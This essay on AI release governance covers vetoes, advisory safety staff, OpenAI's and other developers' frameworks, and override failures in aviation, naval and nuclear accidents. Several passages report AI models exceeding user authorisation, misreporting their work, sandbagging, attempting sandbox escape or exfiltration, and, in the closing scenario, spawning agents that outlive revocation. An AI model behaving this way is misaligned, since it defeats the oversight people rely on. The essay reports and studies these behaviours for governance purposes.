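It was also unclear at first what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Mowshowitz observed that the company could block one method within days, but that no developer could promise that nobody would find another. The narrower fix was eventually enough. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, then did the same for Fable 5 once Anthropic's new classifier blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez gives the episode some credit because the models returned in stages, based on evidence.

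He is more critical of the order's legal basis, which the government did not state. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly declined to require approval before release. The Commerce Department relied instead on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. This made the stop a poor fit for the problem, since an American hacker could have used the same bypass. It would have made more sense to suspend Fable 5's answers to security questions until Anthropic fixed the classifier.

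The government could also delay a release by asking the company to wait. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that June at the government's request, though under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request much like a veto, even though there is no formal decision it can appeal.

The case still offers some support for an outside veto. If Sacks's account is right, the company with the most to lose from a withdrawal had looked at the evidence and decided to keep selling, and only an outsider could have overruled it. The stop also took effect quickly. But the government didn't have to show its evidence to anyone independent, say how long the stop would last or offer a fast appeal. Anthropic objected to this and wanted any government block to go through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair,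 clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Rosenbacke and colleagues list similar protections for their supervisor. They would specify what evidence a stop requires, allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and provide a fast right of appeal. A process like this could handle secret evidence. The government could have shown the bypass to a few cleared experts over the weekend and let them confirm or end the suspension by Monday.

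### How independent, and how well informed

Independence from the company doesn't make a body neutral. A government buys AI systems, wants its own country's companies to succeed and may be quarrelling with one of them. Critics suspected that an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US military prompted the June order, though Sacks denied it. A specialist supervisor relies on developers for access and expertise, and its staff may have worked for one of them or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. They suggest fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before supervisors can work for a developer. They admit that these measures would reduce the dependence and make it easier to see, but wouldn't remove it.

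The people with the most power to stop a release now tend to know the least about it. The US government acted on one demonstrated bypass, and OpenAI's committee relies heavily on briefings from the company's leaders. Embedded evaluators may know far more than either, but they can only report what they find. An obvious remedy is to let evaluators impose a short hold, which an independent committee must confirm or lift within a few days. In the Thursday example, an evaluator who noticed the new filter could stop the launch on Wednesday without persuading the executive who set the date.

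With a veto, evaluators could delay employees' work, so employees might talk to them less freely and managers might try to narrow the evaluators' access. The contract would have to guarantee that access and require public disclosure of any restriction on it.

An independent body can also be too cautious. If people blame it for every disaster but never credit it for a successful launch, it will tend to stop too many launches, just as executives tend to stop too few. It can also fail to act when it should. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose that someone review a supervisor's decisions not to act as well as its decisions to stop something.

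Even a well-informed and fair-minded body may take too narrow a view if its only job is to prevent harm from a release. People who defend computer systems against attack had access to Mythos 5, and the June order took it away from them along with everyone else. A body that considered only the model's danger would have no reason to count that loss.

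## The view that safety staff advise and executives decide

People who want safety staff to advise and executives to decide expect that any group whose only job is to prevent harm will overlook losses like the cyber-defenders' loss of Mythos 5. They would give the decision to someone responsible for everything a release affects, including the people it would help, and accountable for the result.

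On this view, a release decision involves judging how likely and how serious the harm from the model would be, and then judging whether that risk is worth taking. Suppose the safety lead estimates a 3 percent chance that the new filter lets through dangerous requests the old one would have blocked. Safety staff are the right people to make that estimate. But whether 3 percent is low enough also depends on what customers would do with the model and how a week's delay would affect them.

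OpenAI faced this kind of trade-off in September 2026, when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model fell slightly short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that keeping a model within its permissions is in tension with stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less than earlier models. A team that counted only unauthorised actions would have missed that improvement, so somebody had to weigh it against the unauthorised actions. CBS News did not report who made the decision to hold back the model.

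Defenders of this view also worry that a veto lets everyone else stop thinking about safety. If the safety lead can block the launch, the head of product may treat the lead's silence as approval. An executive who must personally accept the risk has more reason to ask what the safety team tested. Microsoft has adopted part of this idea by making senior executives the explicit owners of AI risks. It was the only one of twelve developers to designate explicit risk owners, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

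Advisers may also speak more freely if they don't make the decision. A safety lead could write "probably fine, but we tested the wrong filter" without cancelling the release. If the lead held a veto, colleagues would want to know whether the lead was about to use it, and the lead might keep quiet until surer. But advisers who see executives reject their warnings may also stop giving them. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger at AI companies.

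The safety team's partial view of a release is another reason to let an executive decide. The safety lead may not know that engineers could restore an older filter in an hour, or that the sales team could limit the launch to fifty customers. An executive who hears from all of them might find a better option than either launching or waiting. But the executive's view is partial too, and they learn the safety facts second-hand. The argument supports giving the decision to whoever collects reports from every team, so it fails if the executive doesn't ask for them.

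In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the people who build its models. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety work, left the company and Jain temporarily replaced him. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. Early advice is easier to follow. The safety team could have tested the filter change in time if somebody had asked them before making it.

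The drawback is that the same executive now oversees both research and the people who might want to slow it down, whereas NASA deliberately keeps those chains of command separate. Glaese did defend a halt the following month. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that she insisted staff could not continue training runs until they met new safety requirements, however long that took.

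It is less clear what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters for an advisory system because safety staff soon have little to tell executives if no one is investigating the risks.

### Who would take a job with a veto

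During an online debate about OpenAI's framework, one participant suggested giving the head of the Preparedness team and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group a veto over development and deployment. Another replied that the veto would change who got those jobs. Executives have a reason to appoint someone who will rarely block their launches if the job comes with the power to do so. They can more easily tolerate a sharp and stubborn critic who can only advise. Adding a veto might therefore mean the company gets someone who doesn't find problems.

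Some invented numbers show when this would matter. Suppose the adviser spots 80 percent of serious problems, and the veto-holder spots 40 percent and blocks the release every time. If executives follow the adviser's warnings 70 percent of the time, the adviser prevents 56 percent of the problems and does better than the veto-holder. If executives listen only 30 percent of the time, the adviser prevents just 24 percent. In general, the adviser prevents more whenever

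*p* > *v* / *a*,

where *a* and *v* are the shares of problems that the adviser and the veto-holder spot, and *p* is how often executives follow the adviser. With these numbers, executives would have to listen more than half the time. The calculation leaves out wrong stops, which would count against whichever person raised more false alarms.

The argument depends heavily on who makes the appointment. A chief executive has much more reason than an independent board to avoid giving a veto to someone strict. Executives may also avoid appointing a persuasive adviser, because someone whose warnings usually succeed is nearly as inconvenient as someone with a veto. Some of the best candidates might also refuse a purely advisory job.

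A company could also separate investigating from deciding by hiring the best investigators it can find, giving them no veto, and letting a board committee that reads their findings block a release. OpenAI's structure resembles this on paper, so the selection argument is a stronger objection to giving its internal safety staff a veto than to the board's power.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

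OpenAI's decision rules come from several documents of different ages. According to Constantin, the company concluded in August 2026 that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version to rate Astra, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since.

A new model starts in the research stage. OpenAI said in November that it trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. It relies heavily on containment at this stage because it can't yet be confident how the model will behave. It also measures "monitorability", how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes the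 plan down.

Before employees can use the model for practical work, a safety review has to judge whether its protections are enough for wider access. The sandbox matters less after that. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring during internal use. The company watches especially for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. A model with hard-to-read reasoning might therefore be acceptable in a sandbox but fail the review for internal use.

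OpenAI sets further requirements according to what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it requires them during development as well. In the framework itself, OpenAI also commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it specifies safeguards that are good enough for that level. The rating is therefore a large part of the decision, because a model that OpenAI rates just below Critical is not subject to the halt.

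To support the rating, OpenAI staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports, judges the model's level and the remaining risk, and recommends what to do next. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

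The Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments, so an ordinary safety lead would be advising a group that itself only gives advice. In the Thursday example, the Capabilities Report would cover the half-finished hacking tests, and the Safeguards Report would cover the filter. If nobody had updated the Safeguards Report since Friday, the group would be making a recommendation about a filter that OpenAI no longer used.

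*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a rule that also lets leadership decide without the group. This is sensible because the group could otherwise block a release by failing to meet, but an executive in a hurry could use the same rule to avoid advice they expected to dislike. The wording of OpenAI's November post is also too vague to show whether every stage review reaches the group.

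OpenAI's documents also define the harm they aim to prevent differently. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. An adviser and an executive using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the risk was serious enough to stop a release.

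### What six developers' rules provide

The table compares OpenAI's rules with those of five other developers. The entries for those five come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of policies from before February 2026. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and the others may have changed theirs. "Not reported" means that SaferAI mentioned no such rule, but the company may still have had one.

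| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Must anyone record dissent? | What happens if information is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025; *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board | The 2026 framework requires written reasons for accepting risk but no record of dissent | No general rule; OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold, and it uses a cautious upper estimate if a model may be sandbagging |
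| Anthropic: *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, May 2025 (version 3 replaced it in February 2026) | Internal teams, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not reported; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision | Partly: the Trust receives internal feedback before deployment | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind: version before February 2026 | Not reported | Unclear; the company refers to governance bodies without identifying them | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; the company may revise its safety case after release |
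| Meta: version before February 2026 | Company leaders from several disciplines, with outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft: version before February 2026 | Not reported | Designated senior executives | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; the company retests models at least every six months |
| xAI: August 2025 | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

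Under Anthropic's former policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve relevant training and deployment decisions, which seems to go beyond giving advice. But SaferAI could not tell whether the officer was meant to make those decisions or to challenge the people who did. If the officer had to do both, there would be nobody to challenge the officer's own decisions.

### How SaferAI scored advice and challenge

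SaferAI scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0 percent on any criterion it didn't mention and could score up to 100 percent on the others. Governance made up a quarter of the total score. One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

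The median governance score was 20 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 49 percent, followed by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, at 38 percent and OpenAI at 35 percent. Microsoft scored 25 percent, xAI 16 percent, Meta 15 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's policy, so G42's high scores deserve some caution.

SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent for having a committee that advises management, and gave Anthropic 10 percent. OpenAI scored only 50 percent on whether anyone could challenge management's decisions, which tied it with G42 and NVIDIA for the highest score. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on that question, but ten scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions. Developers had evidently put more work into describing how they approve a model than how an employee might dispute the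 approval.

SaferAI's scores for "escalation" mostly concern how a company responds to an incident, for example by pausing training after a security breach. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 percent, because it promised regular safety drills. Such procedures don't help a safety lead who disagrees with a launch before anything has gone wrong.

A separate score for whether staff can speak up comes closer. Anthropic and G42 both received 90 percent. Anthropic promised employees a way to report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and protection from retaliation. Yet a rushed launch may not breach any policy, in which case a safety lead who thinks the evidence is too thin would have no violation to report.

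These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company with careful habits and a vague policy would score badly. SaferAI also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. A company that combined the best governance rules already in use at the twelve companies would have scored 75 percent. Companies could therefore copy stronger rules from one another, such as the one at the Korean company Naver, where the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

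### Whether anyone pays for ignoring advice

The obvious objection to an advisory system is that executives can ignore the advice and lose nothing. If the safety lead recommends waiting and the head of product launches anyway, the safety lead has annoyed the people who decide their promotion, while the company meets its date and probably no serious harm follows that week.

Written commitments don't always change this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI reports that xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. An earlier draft of xAI's policy had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final policy, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

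Defenders reply that a company can make it risky for executives to ignore advice. It can require executives to give their reasons in writing, name the person who made the decision, and have the board review the decision. An executive who overrides a warning then leaves evidence that they knew about it.

OpenAI does some of this. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that justification. The list of changes may be more useful than the justification itself. Suppose an executive had approved Thursday's launch two weeks earlier, on the condition that the tested filter stayed in place. Anyone who learned about Friday's change could then point out that the approval no longer applied.

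However, the framework requires only that the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification, where available and appropriate. It doesn't require the executive to record what the group recommended, who disagreed or why leadership rejected the advice. At NASA, dissenters at least receive a written decision they can appeal.

Written reasons also have little effect unless somebody with power reads them. An investigator or a court might read them after an accident, but it can be hard to trace a cyberattack back to one model. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a week's delay costs $10 million, releasing on time would still be cheaper than waiting, even if the developer were certain to be fined.

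Board review could be a stronger incentive, since the board can reverse the decision and replace the executive. But if the board objects only after the launch, it may be too late, especially if the company has published the weights. OpenAI's committee also isn't required to review decisions, so it first has to find out that someone objected.

A company could fix much of this by automatically sending every rejected recommendation to the board committee. If a release can't be undone, the company could also delay it until the executive has answered the recommendation in writing and the committee has had a day to read both. The executive would still make the decision, and the written answer could be short. But it would have to admit that the safety team had tested the wrong filter, and an executive who had to sign that admission might well decide to spend Wednesday testing the right one.

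## Whether an override works when its holder does not know what the system controls or reads

Testing the right filter before launch would make the release safer, but the model may still do something unexpected afterward, and then somebody has to override it by taking control from it. Arguments about who should hold an override tend to assume that it will work. Pilots, sailors and reactor operators have all used overrides on systems they misunderstood, with results ranging from a safe landing to a partial meltdown.

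Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a person or computer controlling a process needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, feedback about its current state and a correct model of how it works. She takes these conditions from Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics.

An override can fail in at least four ways. Suppose an engineer should shut off a newly launched model because it is answering dangerous requests. Her manager may have given her the wrong goal by telling her to keep the service running above all else. Her off-switch may reach only one of the two data centres that run the model. Her dashboard may be an hour out of date. Or she may wrongly believe that the old filter is still in place and spend the morning looking for a fault in it. This last problem can be the hardest to notice because her switch and dashboard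 both work.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show all of this in unusual detail because investigators recovered the flight recorders. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

### The system the pilots did not know about

On both flights the pilots were struggling against software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward, which made the nose tend to rise when it was already pointing steeply upward. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots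 call this kind of adjustment trim.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX measures this with a small vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them per flight. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only when the vane showed a high angle and a separate measurement showed strong acceleration. Boeing concluded from flight tests in 2016 that the MAX needed MCAS at low speeds too. The tail has less effect at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees per activation. It also dropped the acceleration condition, because strong acceleration doesn't occur in slow flight. After these changes, one faulty vane could activate MCAS just after take-off.

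The limit applied to each activation separately, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. It stopped when a pilot used the electric trim switches, but started again five seconds after the pilot let go if the vane still showed a high angle. On Ethiopian 302, the stabiliser stood at 4.6 units before the first activation, on a cockpit scale where one unit is one degree and zero is the nose-down end. Two full, uncorrected activations would have moved it to zero.

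Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to analyse in detail how a single broken sensor could cause one. The rating rested partly on an assumption that pilots would start to counter MCAS within three seconds. By then it would have moved the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees, a third of a full activation. The Lion Air 610 crew first used the trim switches about 11 seconds after the first activation. The Ethiopian 302 crew took 14 seconds, although the captain was already pulling on the control column.

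Boeing had some warning that three seconds was optimistic. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. When the company later tested pilots' reactions, it moved the stabiliser but didn't reproduce the false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings that a broken vane would also cause.

Boeing also left an explanation of MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It reasoned that pilots already had a checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves without being commanded to, and that this checklist worked whatever the cause. This is a serious argument, since someone who smells gas can close the main valve without knowing which pipe is leaking. But it holds only if the pilots recognise the runaway and can still fly the aircraft after following the checklist.

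### Four overrides on three flights

On the evening before the accident, a different crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault and landed safely. That makes three flights on which pilots tried to override MCAS without fully understanding it.

On the two Lion Air flights, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. Engineers in Denpasar had fitted it a few hours before the evening flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the engineer did not record the readings from the installation test, and photographs offered as evidence of the test did not show the accident aircraft. On Ethiopian 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the right showed about 15. In each cockpit, the captain's column began to shake to warn of a stall,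 and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

The most natural response was to pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this also interrupted automatic trim that was pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS because it wanted MCAS to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up. On the MAX, pulling moved only the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. During the evening flight, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. On Lion Air 610, the force on the first officer's column rose from 65 to 93 pounds in the last half minute.

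The Ethiopian pilots pulled hardest, with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) over two and a half minutes, according to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. Pulling could delay the dive but not remove its cause, and it left neither pilot much attention for anything else.

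The trim switches on the control wheel were more effective, and on Lion Air 610 this may have made the problem harder to see. KNKT counted 21 MCAS activations in the five minutes before the captain handed over control, and the crew countered each one by trimming the nose back up. The stabiliser never fell below 4.5 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the cause in the wrong checklist. The captain had asked him for the one on unreliable airspeed, which took him minutes to find, and he was still reading it two and a half minutes after he started.

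The captain then asked the first officer to fly. KNKT's account of the handover includes no warning that the aircraft needed constant trimming. In the last 55 seconds, MCAS pushed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for 10 seconds. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer had the same switches as the captain and knew how to use them, but he probably didn't know how much the captain had been using them.

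The crew had found another override without realising it. MCAS worked only when the wing flaps were fully retracted. When the nose first dropped, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and MCAS stayed off for more than two and a half minutes. Then somebody retracted the flaps, and MCAS started as soon as they were in. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the decision. Pilots who knew about MCAS could have left the flaps out and flown back to the airport.

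The two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They stopped MCAS on both flights where pilots used them. On the evening flight, the captain noticed that the nose-down trim returned whenever the first officer stopped trimming, and he switched the motor off. He turned it back on to check, the problem came back, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. He had never heard of MCAS, so Boeing was right that a pilot could stop it without knowing what it was.

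His success did not help the next crew. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), he reported the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the feel of the control column, but not the shaking column, the nose-down movements or his use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The crew of Lion Air 610 took off less than four hours later and did not use the cutout switches. The fault didn't look much like a runaway stabiliser, because the trim came in bursts that stopped whenever the captain pressed a button.

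Pilots had been told more by the time of the Ethiopian flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, though without formal training. The instructions evidently helped. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew used them 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. When MCAS activated again five seconds later, the stabiliser didn't move.

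But the switches froze the stabiliser at 2.3 units, half its earlier setting, and disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim, so pilots could in principle have kept their own. Boeing changed this on the MAX, where either switch cut off both.

That left the hand wheel, which turns the stabiliser through cables. It had worked on the evening flight, and the crew of Lion Air 610 never reached the point of needing it. On Ethiopian 302 the first officer tried it, and nine seconds later told the captain it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was flying at about 340 knots, its maximum permitted speed. At that speed, with both pilots pulling back on the control columns, air pressure on the tail can make the wheel too stiff to turn.

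About a minute later, the crew apparently switched the motor back on. They briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The recording ended 23 seconds after MCAS activated. The captain on the evening flight had also switched the motor back on, but this did little harm because he did it at a manageable speed and was ready to switch it off again.

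Investigators disagreed about how far this crew could have saved the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board, quoted in Aviation Week, concluded that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered. In its comments on the Ethiopian report, the NTSB added that Boeing had given every operator information about MCAS four months earlier. The NTSB was partly right. The crew could have reduced power. They could also have held the trim switches until the column felt light before cutting off the motor, a step mentioned in a note in the instructions. But these pilots knew the right switch and used it quickly, and they still died, because the switch worked well only after other steps, which they had to take in the right order while the column shook. Showing people the conditions in which an override works is much more useful than telling them it exists.

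### The FAA staff who could have asked for more training

Pilots can't ask for training on a system they haven't been told about. The Aircraft Evaluation Group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for deciding what pilots must learn before they fly a new version of an aircraft. It could have insisted on simulator practice with MCAS and on a description in the manuals.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the group to leave MCAS out of the manuals. The group agreed, believing that MCAS operated only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres that an airline pilot would hardly ever fly. At about the same time, Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds. The technical pilot seems to have learned this only in November, when MCAS activated during a simulator session. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators.

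Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the training short, and nobody there then corrected the group's understanding. In July 2017 the group published training requirements that did not mention MCAS, and pilots who already flew the 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers did not keep him informed either.

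Other FAA staff did know that MCAS had grown, because some of them took part in its flight tests, but no one at the agency combined what they knew. After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) adds that the panel blamed the FAA's "limited involvement" as well as its poor awareness of what MCAS did. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) more bluntly describes "grossly insufficient oversight by the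 FAA".

In Leveson's terms, the Aircraft Evaluation Group had a suitable goal and the means to act on it, but its model of MCAS was out of date and it received no feedback that would have shown this. The group relied on the same incomplete description as the pilots it was supposed to protect, so they had the same gap in their knowledge. This weakened the second line of defence that regulators usually expect a separate reviewer to provide.

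### A warship with the steering at another station

The pilots of the MAX did not know that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, the sailors on the bridge had too little training in transferring steering between stations and lost track of which one had control.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was approaching the busy strait off Singapore. The captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling the speed at the same time, so he ordered another sailor to control the speed from the next console. While transferring the engine controls on the consoles' touchscreens, the sailors also transferred the steering to that console, and nobody noticed. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no effect and reported that he had lost steering, although it still worked from the other console.

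The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The sailor in charge of the speed did not realise that the two propellers were controlled separately, and he slowed only one of them. This turned the ship more sharply to the left, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Steering control passed between several stations before sailors in an emergency compartment at the stern took it, too late to avoid the tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died.

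US investigators found that the crew had been using a backup mode in which sailors at one station could take the steering without agreement from those at the other. This mode is useful when a console is damaged and can't be used to hand over control. But it also let a sailor take control by accident, and each attempt to regain it made it less clear who had it. The crew needed better training and a large, obvious sign at every station showing where the steering was, rather than more overrides, which would not have helped.

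### The override that damaged a reactor

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators wrongly overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, a pump failure caused one of the plant's two reactors to shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

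A light in the control room was meant to show whether the valve was open. When it went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light was wired to the command, so its going out meant only that the control system had cut the power that held the valve open. No instrument measured the valve's position directly. There were other clues that the valve was still open, such as high temperatures in the pipe beyond it, but the operators had other explanations for those.

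After about two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank called the pressuriser, which is normally a good guide. With the valve open, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, so they cut the emergency flow to a fraction of its normal rate.

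Closing a backup valve would have ended the leak, but nobody did so for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suggested it. About half the core melted. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but it destroyed the reactor. The presidential commission that investigated it concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

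The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to protect the plant, had effective controls, and acted sensibly on what they believed. The accident is therefore an awkward case for the view that letting a person overrule a dangerous machine is always the answer. The outcome of an override depends on whether the person or the machine has the better information, and that morning the indicator light and the pressuriser level both misled the operators.

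### Five rules for an override

These accidents suggest some rules for designers who don't know which fault will occur. The sailors on the McCain and the pilots of the MAX both needed to see who or what was in control. The pilots could see the trim wheels turn beside their knees whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser, but the wheels also turned for routine automatic adjustments, so a busy pilot could learn very little from their movement. The pilots would have learned far more from a screen that named the system moving the stabiliser.

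The display should also show the measured state of the system. A light that shows only the command sent will be correct nearly every time, so people learn to trust it. But it will be wrong when the equipment fails to carry out the command, which is when they most need to know the actual state.

An override should not depend on the input that may be faulty. The Ethiopian pilots tried four times to engage the autopilot, presumably to steady the aircraft. It engaged once, for 32 seconds, and lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that the aircraft's computers had calculated from the broken left vane, which soon afterwards set off MCAS. Boeing has since made MCAS compare the two vanes and stay off if they disagree. The comparison can't show which vane is right, but a disagreement is enough reason for the software not to act.

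Designers must also define a safe state and make sure that the override leads to it. The cutout switches stopped the motor, which would have been safe if the stabiliser had been near its normal position. With the stabiliser at 2.3 units and the aircraft flying at 340 knots, stopping the motor left the crew with an aircraft that two people could barely hold level. At Three Mile Island, the safe state was a core covered with water, and someone who kept that in mind would have been slower to turn down the pumps. Operators should therefore need stronger evidence to switch off a protection than to switch one on.

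The last rule is to test the override again whenever the system's control authority grows. When Boeing raised MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, pilots' existing means of resisting it became much weaker, even though the column and trim switches had not changed. The FAA (2022) later listed the system's trim authority as a separate safety issue, alongside its reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation. Boeing says the corrected MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading and that pilots can always overcome it with the column.

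### A model that gets new permissions after its review

AI developers can change a model's access more easily than Boeing could change an aircraft. Suppose a safety team reviews an AI agent that can read a company's code and suggest changes. The override is for an on-call engineer to revoke the agent's account. A month later, another team lets the agent install its changes on live servers and start other agents to help it. Nobody repeats the safety review because the model is the same.

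The engineer's override is now much weaker because revoking the account stops one agent but perhaps not the others it has started, which may have accounts of their own. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In the incidents he studied where nobody stopped an agentic system, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop it, whereas for economic and informational harms they mostly lacked the legal authority. The engineer needs a current list of every running agent, with the account it uses and the person who approved it.

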